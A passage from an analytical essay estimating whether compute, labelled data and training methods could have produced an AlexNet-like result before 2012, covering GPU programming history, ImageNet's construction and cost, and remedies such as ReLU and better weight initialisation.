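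ASCI Red's ten days are the most optimistic figure in the table. AlexNet updates its weights after every 128 pictures, so about 70 processors would have had to share the work on each picture and combine their results before the next update. Later experience suggests that they would have wasted most of their time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) contrasts a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, with a paper a year later that reported the same task done with four GPUs and two cores. That is about 4,000 cores per GPU, but Raina and colleagues' speed-ups imply that one card did the work of only 26 to 145 cores. The two experiments used different chips and may not have taken equally long, but coordination probably wasted most of the capacity of Google's cores.

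A single run also understates the computing needed, because Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it. Suppose the whole project took as much computing as twenty full runs. With 8800 GTXs this comes to about 1,040 card-days, or three cards running for a year if memory were no obstacle. Twenty-eight desktop PCs, at their faster speed, could do the same amount of arithmetic in a year, but each run would take sixteen months, so the runs would have to overlap and none could build on the results of another. On ASCI Red, if its price is spread over five years of use, one ten-day run would cost about $270,000 and twenty runs about $5.5 million, without electricity or staff. The twenty runs would also take 200 days, and no government would have lent a weapons computer for that long for research on labelling photographs.

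A run of this size was possible in 1997, but nobody interested in image recognition could have afforded it. By 2007, a university group could have bought the hardware for the price of a few good PCs.

### Cheaper versions of the run

A team could have beaten hand-designed features with less computation than AlexNet's full run, since even a single network had an error of 18.2%, well below the runner-up's 26.2%. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compared the error rates of ImageNet models with the computing power they used. In its two fits, a model with a tenth of the computation has about 1.2 or 1.3 times the error. AlexNet's error would then have been between 21% and 24%, still better than the runner-up's. This is only a rough guide, because the fits used mostly later networks and a stricter measure of error. But if it is roughly right,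 a convincing demonstration would have taken about five days on an 8800 GTX, or five months on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 of the kind on sale in 2004.

Better methods would have cut the cost even further. By 2019 researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. With 2019 methods, the 2006 desktop PC would have finished in roughly 11 to 45 days. Nobody had those methods in 2006, but the gain shows that the cost of a result depends on know-how as well as on chips. Hinton was judging by the methods he knew when he called the computers of the 1990s thousands of times too slow.

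### Getting a graphics card to train a network

A GPU is fast because it has hundreds of simple processing units where an ordinary processor has a few complicated ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a core that runs four times as fast as another but uses about sixteen times as much electrical power. For the same power, a designer can have sixteen of the slower cores, which together do four times as much work. This only helps if the user can program the GPU and the work splits into many similar pieces, as it does in a neural network, where thousands of units multiply and add independently.

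Before 2007, researchers had to present every calculation to the graphics card as a drawing job. They stored the weights and inputs as images, wrote a short program of the kind that normally colours one pixel, and had the card draw a rectangle. Each pixel's colour was one result, and the researchers read the finished picture back as a table of numbers. A pixel program could read from anywhere in its input images but write only to its own pixel. Adding up a long list of values, which backpropagation does constantly, could therefore take several drawings in a row.

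People tried running neural networks on GPUs anyway. In 2004 a text-detection system in South Korea ran its neural network about twenty times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, though the network had already been trained. Microsoft had begun work on training even earlier. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard described how to run neural networks and other learning methods on a GPU in *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, a patent application with a priority date of December 2003. Steinkraus and Simard had just published their MNIST results, which improved with longer training, so they had an obvious reason to want more speed.

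Their 2005 paper with Ian Buck, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, opens by warning that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because of its cost, obsolescence and poor software. Graphics cards avoided the cost problem, since every PC already had one. But a plain two-layer network ran only a little over three times faster on a graphics card than on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard extended the work to convolutional networks for reading documents, and their program ran about four times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU.

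A speedup of three or four times wasn't a strong reason to switch to graphics cards. At the usual rate of progress, a researcher who waited about three years would have had a processor three times as fast, without rewriting any code. The early programs were also rigid. Raschka notes in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* that the versions before 2011 were mostly hard-coded and could not, for instance, update the weights after each image. In 2005, the evidence supported sceptics who saw graphics cards as a curiosity.

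Nvidia changed this with CUDA, a programming system it announced in November 2006 with the 8800 GTX and released the following year. Researchers could now program the card in a version of C, a language most of them already knew. To multiply two tables of numbers, a programmer wrote the steps for one entry of the answer and told the card to run thousands of copies, called threads, at once. A thread could write its result anywhere in the card's main memory. Threads in the same group also shared a small, very fast memory of their own, so they could all use a block of weights after loading it once. Nvidia supplied ready-made routines for the most common table operations, which make up most of the work in a fully connected layer.

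CUDA did not make the programming easy. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two tables of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, with 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving the numbers to and from the card. They therefore kept all the weights on the card permanently and sent over training examples in large batches, which made memory even more important. The card was then between 13 and 73 times as fast as their dual-core processor, and it trained a four-layer network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks.

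The higher figure is partly due to the processor slowing down on the largest network. The card ran only about 15% faster there than on the medium-sized network, where the speed-up was 16, while the processor's speed fell by three quarters. The lower figure is therefore probably a better guide to the card's general advantage, but even a 16-fold speed-up was equivalent to about seven years of improvement in processors.

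Researchers in Bonn also reported in 2009 that they could train convolutional networks about a hundred times faster by using CUDA. They had high-resolution photographs in mind, and thought few people had explored whether such networks would work on them. In 2010 Cireşan used a graphics card to train a large plain network on handwritten digits.

Thompson and colleagues give a lower estimate of the initial speed-up from GPUs, 5 to 15 times, rising to more than 35 by 2012, and they treat this as the turning point for deep learning. The lower range comes from Raina and colleagues' second experiment, on a method called sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few learned parts. The same paper reported larger speed-ups for neural networks. For the figure of 35, Thompson and colleagues cite a 2017 Nvidia performance guide, which is weak evidence about 2012, and Nvidia has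 a commercial interest in the result because it sells GPUs.

One tool still missing in 2009 was fast, flexible code for convolution on a GPU. Krizhevsky wrote such a program, cuda-convnet, which remained the industry standard for several years, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*. People knew in principle how to write it, so it is fair to count it as available to anyone who could put in the work. It took an unusually good programmer some months, which would cost far more than the cards but was well within the means of a university laboratory.

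### AlexNet against the trend

If computing power was the limit, researchers before 2012 should have been using about as much as they could get. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 notable systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the rate at which chips improved. It then doubled about every six months until 2022, excluding a group of much larger models that first appeared in 2015.

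Their trend line for the earlier period reaches 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at about the end of 2009. If the old rate had continued until September 2012, it would have reached about 6 × 10¹⁴, and AlexNet used roughly 800 times as much. Starting from LeNet-5 instead also puts AlexNet about 800 times above the trend. LeNet-5 has about 340,000 connections and was trained with 20 passes through 60,000 digits, which comes to about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP. AlexNet took 190,000 times as much computation 14 years later, when growth at the old rate would have given a factor of 240.

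The size of the gap depends on where the old trend ends. When Sevilla and colleagues include systems from 2010 and 2011, the trend line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵, and AlexNet used only about 110 times as much computing power as the extended line predicts. This longer trend is based on just 26 systems, and several of the newest had already been trained on GPUs. AlexNet therefore looks more like a large step in a change already two or three years old than a leap by one team.

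The gap of 800 comes from a longer run and faster hardware. A desktop processor in 2009 that sustained 10 billion FLOP per second would have finished a run of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in less than six hours. AlexNet ran for 5.5 days, about 24 times as long, on two graphics cards that together were about a hundred times as fast as that processor. Ordinary progress from 2009 to 2012 would have accounted for a factor of about three in that speedup, which leaves a factor of about 33 for the switch to a pair of graphics cards. Multiplying 24 by 33 gives close to 800.

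The factor of 24 was computing power that researchers had but didn't use. A typical notable system of 2009 took less computing than one PC could do overnight, and any graduate student could have left a program running for a week. But researchers may have had good reasons to stop. A network trained for longer on a few thousand pictures soon does no more than memorise them. Sevilla and colleagues also count only the final run, and a researcher with eight settings to choose would rather do twenty short runs than one long one.

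The factor of 33 comes closer to a missing tool, though the tool had been on sale since 2007. Sources disagree about how many people were using it by 2010. OpenAI describes GPUs as uncommon in machine learning before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues argue that training large models on them was already common in 2010. They point to work on support vector machines as well as neural networks, and to the spread of deep learning in speech recognition before the ImageNet result. Both could be right, since a technique can be common among the people who build the largest models and still rare in the field as a whole.

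Loss of interest in neural networks seems to have had little effect on the overall growth of computing. OpenAI found that periods of enthusiasm and disappointment are barely visible in the amount of compute used for learning systems from 1959 to 2012. This is consistent with researchers using whatever machines they already had and rarely asking for more. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

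### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known argument that hardware held neural networks back. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were both in place by 1989, yet the field took decades to accept them. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which handle instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. A neural network needs the same few operations performed on millions of numbers at once.

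Neural-network researchers could not have afforded to develop a better chip either. Hooker puts the cost of developing one at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, several times what the Canadian programme spent in eight years. Intel's ETANN and the other specialised machines of the 1980s and 1990s had too few customers to survive, and some of the best-known were built for logic programs rather than neural networks. Sales to millions of video-game players eventually paid for a suitable chip.

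This part of the argument holds up well. The estimates above agree that no interested group could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the 1990s and that graphics cards later made it possible. Some of Hooker's other claims are too strong. She writes that deep networks with multiple layers were impossible to train on ordinary processors, but LeCun trained the seven-layer LeNet-5 on them. Computing power limited the size of the network and its training set, and that limit loosened a little each year.

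Hooker also discusses a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. This may have mattered in the 1980s, but she says better software such as Torch was available from 2002, so a lack of suitable software can't explain much of the neglect of neural networks in the following decade.

She calls the arrival of GPUs a fluke of the early 2000s and training neural networks an entirely unimagined use for them, and this part of her account fits the dates least well. A card in 2005 was only about three times as fast as a processor, so the advantage was still small. It became large between 2007 and 2009. At least one person at Nvidia had certainly imagined this use. Ian Buck, who wrote the 2005 paper with Steinkraus and Simard, gave an Nvidia email address on it and later led the development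 of CUDA. Nvidia designed CUDA to open its chips to general scientific computing, and neural networks were one of many possible uses, not a particularly promising one.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on language research in the era of large models, accepts that hardware guides research but adds that researchers can influence hardware too. Buck's role supports this second point. The essay also advises researchers to write algorithms for new platforms before these are widely available. Simard's group at Microsoft did this with graphics cards in 2003. They were right about the direction, but too early for the speed-up to persuade anyone else.

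*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the hardware lottery can also speed up research, because people concentrate on whatever runs well on current machines, and gives AlexNet's GPU training as an example. This speedup came only after 2012, although the cards and CUDA had been available since 2007. Hooker's argument explains most of the delay before 2007, but not the delay over the next five years, when a suitable card cost less than a conference trip and few vision researchers bought one to train a network.

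## Labelled data: when there was enough to learn from

Affordable graphics cards were no use without labelled pictures to train on. ImageNet first appeared in 2009, so vision researchers seem to have a good excuse for neglecting neural networks before then. The excuse is weaker if a much smaller collection would have been enough, or if somebody could have made a large one earlier.

### Why a large network fails on a few thousand pictures

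A network with enough weights can get its training pictures right by memorising them. If most of the dogs in a small collection stand on grass, the network may learn to rely on the grass and fail to recognise a dog indoors. This is called overfitting. The error on the training pictures keeps falling while the error on new ones stays high.

One rough way to see the danger is to compare how much information the labels contain with how many weights the network has to set. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no answers, so each ImageNet label puts 10 bits of constraint on the network, as Krizhevsky and colleagues point out. With other numbers of categories,

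bits per weight = pictures × log₂(categories) ÷ weights

| Network and training set | Pictures | Bits per label | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3.3 | 60,000 | 3.3 |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 10 | 60 million | 0.2 |
| AlexNet on Caltech 101 | about 3,000 | 6.7 | 60 million | 0.0003 |

Caltech 101 contains pictures of objects in 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on 30 pictures from each. AlexNet would have had about 3,000 weights for every bit of information in those labels. This ratio is only a guide, because a network's structure and training also limit what it can memorise. Even on ImageNet, which is much larger, AlexNet overfitted badly until Krizhevsky added altered copies of the training pictures and used dropout.

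In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University trained a close relative of AlexNet from random weights on 30 pictures per category from Caltech 101. It classified 46.5% of the test pictures correctly. Then they trained the same network on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on the same Caltech pictures. Accuracy rose to 86.5%, compared with 84.3% for the best rival system. They had removed the few pictures that appeared in both collections, so the 40 extra points came from what the network had learned on other photographs.

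Their results also show that the network trained from scratch gained more from extra data than its rival did. When the number of training pictures per category doubled from 15 to 30, the network's accuracy rose from 22.8% to 46.5%, while the rival's rose from 73.2% to 84.3%. The rival had less room to improve, but this looks like the start of the crossing curves that Dotan and Milli describe. The curves were still far from crossing on the larger Caltech 256, where, with 45 pictures per category or about 11,500 in all, the network trained from scratch reached only 31.2%, against 51.9% for the best rival. This network used the methods of 2012, so one from 2005 would presumably have needed even more pictures.

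### Earlier collections and how networks did on them

Caltech 101 came out in 2003, and course notes from the University of Toronto call it the first major dataset for object recognition. Fei-Fei Li, then a doctoral student, checked its roughly 9,000 pictures herself over a few months. PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest that began in 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). It had 20 categories and eventually about 30,000 pictures. LabelMe had about 37,000 pictures by 2007, with hand-drawn outlines around the objects. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) contrast this attention to detail with their own decision to aim for scale.

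LeCun's group found a less laborious way to label images for its NORB collection. The researchers photographed 50 toys from 162 viewpoints under six kinds of lighting, so identifying a toy once in effect labelled all 972 views of it. Half of the 48,600 views were for training. A harder version, with shifted toys and cluttered backgrounds, had about 290,000 training examples.

LeCun compared networks with SVMs on these collections in two talks, *Deep Learning* (2008) and *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2009). The table shows the share of test pictures each method got wrong.

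| Collection | Training pictures | Convolutional network | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, without altered copies | 60,000 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| NORB, plain backgrounds | 24,300 | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| NORB, cluttered backgrounds | about 290,000 | 7.8% | 43.3% |
| Caltech 101 | about 3,000 | 71.0% | 35.4% |

The networks won wherever there were tens of thousands of examples, and lost badly on Caltech 101. But the SVMs on NORB worked from raw pixels, while the one on Caltech 101 used SIFT features, so the NORB result is weak evidence on whether learned features could beat hand-designed ones. NORB's training set also contained only 25 different toys. A vision researcher in 2006 could fairly have objected that recognising toys from odd angles was a different problem from recognising objects in ordinary photographs.

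The failure on Caltech 101 was only partly due to a shortage of pictures. In his 2009 slides, LeCun attributed it to the number of weights, then added "(or so we thought)". He, Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato had been experimenting with a simple system with only one layer of filters. When they dropped the minus sign from every negative filter output, accuracy on Caltech 101 rose from 14.5% to 50.0%. Adding a step that evened out local contrast raised it to 54.2%. With a better classifier on top and no extra pictures, a system of this kind reached 65.0%, about the same as the SIFT-based SVM in the table.

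So poor design accounted for a good part of the gap. The group also found that, with these steps in place, untrained random filters worked about as well as trained ones. Thirty pictures per category were probably too few to teach the filters much, in which case Caltech 101 could not have shown the advantage of learning them. Meanwhile, the best hand-designed systems had moved ahead to 84.3%.

Researchers who believed in neural networks mostly took the shortage of labels as given. In 2007 Ranzato, Huang and colleagues described a method that learned filters from unlabelled pictures and reached 54% accuracy on Caltech 101. LeCun (2010) wrote that convolutional networks needed large amounts of labelled data, and offered further methods for doing without it. This was sensible, since unlabelled photographs were free and plentiful, but it meant that the researchers surest that networks needed more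 labels were generally not collecting them.

Hinton's group was a partial exception. It paid students to label CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures in ten categories, each 32 × 32 pixels, which it released in 2009. Krizhevsky later built a four-layer network that classified 89% of the test pictures correctly. So several thousand pictures per category were enough for a network to do well, at least with ten categories and pictures that small. Vision researchers regarded such thumbnails as a toy problem, much as they did digits.

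### How Li's team made ImageNet

Li joined Princeton in January 2007. She had noticed that recognition programs tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets, and she wanted one that covered every kind of object people commonly meet. She took the categories from WordNet, a database that a Princeton group had been building since 1985. It sorts English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones, so "husky" sits under "working dog", "dog" and "mammal".

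The pictures came from web search engines. According to *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), only about one search result in ten showed the object, so the team needed some 10,000 candidates per category to get 500 to 1,000 good ones. A search engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team got more by adding the name of a broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

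Somebody then had to look at all the candidates. Li's first plan was to pay undergraduates $10 an hour, according to Turing Post. She and her student Jia Deng worked out how long that would take if each candidate needed three checks and a person could check two a second:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That is 19 years of nonstop work, or about 83 years of full-time work. The team also tried letting algorithms choose the pictures, but gave up because the collection could only be as good as the algorithms of the time.

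The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. Workers saw a definition of a category and a page of candidate pictures, and selected the ones that contained the object. Workers make mistakes, and some categories are harder than others, so the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, and used their votes to calculate how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against gave a 97% probability that a picture showed a cat. For a Burmese cat, even three votes in favour gave only 90%, so the program collected more votes. When other people checked a sample of 80 categories, they found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

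ImageNet grew quickly once work started. It had no pictures in July 2008, three million by December and more than 11 million by April 2010, according to History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers*. At the early pace, building a set the size of the contest's 1.2 million training pictures would have taken about two months. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, but the team that organised them was small. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, credited ten other people and one outside firm.

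Few colleagues were enthusiastic. A mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", as Understanding AI recounts from her memoir. Kai Li, a senior professor of computer systems, championed the project, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. Fei-Fei Li writes that her laboratory was close to running out of money for two years, though it could still pay for three people to look at each of the 14 million pictures it kept. The main computer-vision conference accepted the paper in 2009, but as a poster instead of a talk.

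### What the pictures would have cost in 2000 or 2005

Deng and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo for grants but give no total cost. Their assumptions allow a rough estimate of the labelling cost. If one candidate in ten is good, 14 million pictures require about 140 million candidates. The table assumes throughout that each candidate is checked three times, at two pictures a second, and that labellers earn $10 an hour.

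| Collection | Candidates | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 400 million | 167,000 | $1.7 million |
| ImageNet as built | 140 million | 58,000 | $580,000 |
| Contest training set only | 12 million | 5,000 | $50,000 |

Two pictures a second is very fast. At two seconds per picture, every cost would be four times as high, and labelling the contest set would cost $200,000. But Mechanical Turk workers usually earned well under $10 an hour, so Li's team probably paid less than these rates imply. Programming and supervision would add to the cost. Somewhere between $50,000 and $300,000 seems a fair guess for the pictures AlexNet learned from. That is a large sum for one professor, but a technology company or a research agency could easily afford it.

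This was clearly feasible in 2005. Google's image search already covered more than a billion pictures, and a company with its own search engine would not have faced the limit on results that Li's team had to work around. Amazon announced Mechanical Turk in November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*, but a set of this size did not strictly require it. Three to ten people could have done the 5,000 to 20,000 hours of work in a year, and many firms already sold routine data entry.

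The ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University described in 2004, was an even cheaper source of labels. Two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word. Players labelled millions of pictures for free. Deng and colleagues criticise the labels because players tend to type "bird" rather than "sparrow", and because a word such as "bank" has several meanings. Those are faults in a reference collection, but a network could have learned a great deal from a million pictures labelled "bird", "car" and "chair". Only 60,000 of the pictures were public, but Google licensed the game in 2006, so at least one company had a ready supply of labels three years before ImageNet appeared.

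The year 2000 is more doubtful. Google's image search opened in 2001 with about 250 million pictures, and 12 million candidates would have been 5% of them. There would have been too few pictures of rare categories such as individual dog breeds, although a buyer could have chosen more common objects or licensed photographs from a picture library. An agency could have paid for this, but the PCs of 2000 were far too slow for a neural network to make much use of the pictures.

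Data therefore stopped being an obstacle at different times for different groups. A university group that could only use free collections had to wait until 2009 or 2010, but a large company could have had enough pictures by about 2005, before the graphics cards were ready.

### What people knew about the value of more data

The best early argument for paying for a large set of labelled pictures came from research on language. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the labels cost nothing. Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and the accuracy of the learning methods they compared was still rising at that size. Some methods that did worse than others on the small set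 did better on the large one, so a ranking from a million words was a poor guide to which would do best with more data. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its effort between designing algorithms and collecting text.

In their 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already produce transcripts and translations in their ordinary work. People don't routinely list the objects in photographs, so vision researchers had to pay for labels.

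Some evidence also came from vision. In 2008 Antonio Torralba, Fergus and William Freeman collected 80 million thumbnails from search engines, most of them wrongly labelled. A program that merely looked up the most similar pictures did reasonably well. Deng and colleagues tested a better version of this idea on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell substantially when they gave it only 100 pictures per category.

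None of this proved that neural networks in particular would benefit. Li recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data", and the first two contests seemed to support that view, since the winning SVMs improved only slightly on earlier work. She began to wonder whether the collection was too much for most algorithms. But a sponsor in 2005 didn't have to be sure about networks, because Banko and Brill had given good reason to expect that more examples would help some method, and a large labelled collection would also have been useful to SVM researchers. At a few hundred thousand dollars, such a collection looks like a good bet that agencies and companies overlooked, so the lack of labelled pictures seems partly another case of neglect.

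### Speech and text, where data was plentiful

A shortage of labelled pictures cannot be all that held neural networks back, because networks did not win much earlier in fields with plenty of examples. Text is the clearest case, since a program that learns to predict the next word needs no labels. The British National Corpus had offered 100 million words since the mid-1990s, and Banko and Brill had a billion words by 2001. When Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict words in 2003, their larger experiment used 14 million words of news, about a seventieth of what Banko and Brill had used. Five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors. Far more text was available than Bengio and colleagues could process, so computing power was the limit.

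Speech researchers also had a great deal of data. Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations from the early 1990s, contains roughly 260 hours of transcribed speech. At the usual hundred slices a second, that is about 94 million slices for a network to learn from. People only had to type the words, because an existing recogniser could then match each slice to a speech sound. Neighbouring slices are very similar, so a network learns much less from them than it would from 94 million separate photographs, but this was still far more data than vision researchers had.

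Computing power was again a problem for a large network. With 45 million weights, the size Raina and colleagues reached in 2009, ten passes through Switchboard would take

45 million × 6 × 94 million × 10 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This is about half of AlexNet's total. It would have taken a desktop PC from 2006 between nine months and two and a half years, and a GTX 280 about eleven days. Deep networks overtook the standard speech recognisers within a few years of such graphics cards going on sale, and before AlexNet. The timing suggests that a lack of labelled data delayed vision by a few years more than speech, and that a lack of computing power held back both.

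TIMIT, a smaller speech collection from about 1990, complicates this explanation. It has 630 people reading ten sentences each, with every speech sound marked by hand. Its usual training set has about 1.1 million slices of audio, close to the number of pictures in the ImageNet contest. Training a network of 20 million weights for twenty passes through that set takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the 2006 PC could have done in three to ten days. Yet deep networks only began setting records on TIMIT in 2009. By then the recordings were nearly twenty years old and a PC had been able to do the training for at least three years, so researchers must either have lacked a reliable way to train deep networks or not have thought it worth trying.

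## Training methods: what was missing and what was known but unused

In the 1990s, adding layers to a plain neural network often made it harder to train and no more accurate, which may be why deep networks took until 2009 to set records on TIMIT. By 2012 researchers had several remedies, and AlexNet used most of them. Most of the remedies were old, and AlexNet could probably have won without some of the newer ones. If all the remedies had been recent, nobody could have built AlexNet much earlier, even with enough computing power and images.

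### Vanishing gradients

The trouble starts with the curve f that each unit applies to its weighted sum. For years the usual choice was the sigmoid,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is f(x) × (1 − f(x)). This is 0.25 at x = 0 and falls towards zero on either side, where the curve flattens out. Each time backpropagation carries the error signal back through a unit, it multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the curve. In a chain of eight layers with one unit each and every weight equal to 1, the share of the signal that reaches the first layer is at most

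0.25⁸ = 1/65,536 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

If each unit's sum is 2 instead of 0, the slope is 0.105 and the share is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The first layer's weights then hardly change, and the later layers can use only the features that the random starting weights produce. A larger step size doesn't help, because it speeds up every layer equally, so the last layer starts to overshoot.

Sepp Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich and later explained it in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. With a sigmoid, the error signal shrinks at every step where the weight is below 4. Larger weights don't prevent this, because they push units onto the flat parts of the curve. If the previous unit outputs 0.5, a weight of 4 brings the next unit's sum to 2, where the slope is 0.105. The signal is then multiplied by 4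 × 0.105, or 0.42, and after eight such layers 0.1% of it remains.

Hochreiter was studying recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their own outputs back in, so remembering something from ten steps ago is like training through ten layers. In one test, a network had to recall the first symbol of a sequence at the end. A standard training method succeeded in up to 78% of runs when the gap was four steps, but never when it was ten, even after five million sequences. By 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had a working solution for this kind of deep network, called long short-term memory (LSTM). It has special units that carry a value forward unchanged, so the training signal doesn't shrink on its way back, and it could handle gaps of 1,000 steps.

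The eight-unit chain exaggerates the problem for image networks. In a wide layer the signal travels back along many paths, and although some of them cancel, their total is usually larger than the signal from a single path. LeCun also avoided the plain sigmoid in LeNet-5 by using a stretched tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from negative to positive values and has a slope of 1.14 at zero. The seven-layer LeNet-5 trained well with backpropagation alone in 1998. Vanishing gradients were a serious obstacle to deep networks without shared filters, but AlexNet, like LeNet-5, was a convolutional network.

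### Better starting weights

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out how the random starting weights affect the signal. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal (a measure of its spread) by n × v, where n is the number of inputs to each unit and v is the variance of the weights. A common recipe drew weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their variance is 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the signal's variance to a third, and five layers cut it to 0.4%. Glorot and Bengio proposed instead

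v = 2 / (inputs to the layer + outputs from the layer)

which is a compromise between preserving the signal on the way forward and preserving it on the way back. When all layers have the same width, v is 1/n and the variance stays constant in both directions.

They tested this on networks with up to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output), each with 1,000 units. Shapeset is an endless supply of computer-generated pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. The ImageNet column shows results on small grey thumbnails in ten broad categories.

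| Curve and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet thumbnails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.2% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.6% | 1.6% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

When sigmoid networks were trained on Shapeset, the outputs of the last hidden layer soon dropped to almost zero, where the sigmoid is flat, and learning in the layers below stalled. Networks with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but those with five never did. Switching to tanh fixed most of this. The new starting weights then removed over 40% of the remaining errors on Shapeset, but lowered the error rate on small photographs by only two or three percentage points.

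LeCun and three co-authors had already recommended both fixes, tanh and a weight variance of 1/n, in a 1998 guide to training. The 2010 formula gives the same variance when layers have equal width. Glorot and Bengio explained the rule, extended it and measured its effect on deep networks.

AlexNet didn't follow the rule. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew the weights in every layer from the same distribution, with a variance of 0.0001. A unit in the second layer has 1,200 inputs, so n × v is 0.12, worse than the old recipe's one third. They set the constant b to 1 in most layers so that units would start with positive sums, and the network still trained.

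### Rectified linear units

AlexNet's units used the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which is simply

f(x) = max(0, x)

The rectified linear function has a slope of 1 when a unit's summed input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Along a path of active units, the function doesn't weaken the training signal, however many layers there are, and only the weights affect the signal's size. But a unit whose summed input is negative for every example gets no signal and stops learning.

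Kunihiko Fukushima used ReLU in a model of vision in 1969, but it became common only in recent years, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. In 2009, LeCun's group showed how much a related function, the absolute value, improved results on Caltech 101. In 2010, Vinod Nair and Hinton used ReLU in networks that recognised objects and faces.

Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with ReLU reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than one with tanh, using the best step size for each. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older activation functions. If the factor of six carries over to AlexNet, a run with tanh would have taken about 33 days instead of 5.5. That is possible, but impractical for someone who wants to try many designs. DanNet still used tanh when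 it won its contests in 2011.

### Altered copies and dropout

AlexNet also needed protection against overfitting. The oldest remedy was to train on altered copies of the pictures. Larry Yaeger and others at Apple had trained a handwriting recogniser this way by 1996, and LeCun's group did the same with LeNet-5.

Simard and colleagues made their elastic copies of digits by shifting each pixel by a small random amount, then smoothing the shifts so that neighboring pixels moved together. The smoothing had to be moderate, because too little broke up the digit and too much merely moved the whole digit over. Training on these copies cut their two-layer network's error on MNIST from 1.6% to 0.7% without changing the network's design.

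The AlexNet team used simpler changes. They shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and trained on random 224 × 224 crops, half of them mirrored, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. They also randomly varied the colour and brightness of the lighting. The CPU prepared the next batch while the graphics cards worked on the current one, so making the copies added no training time. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, overfitting without the crops would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

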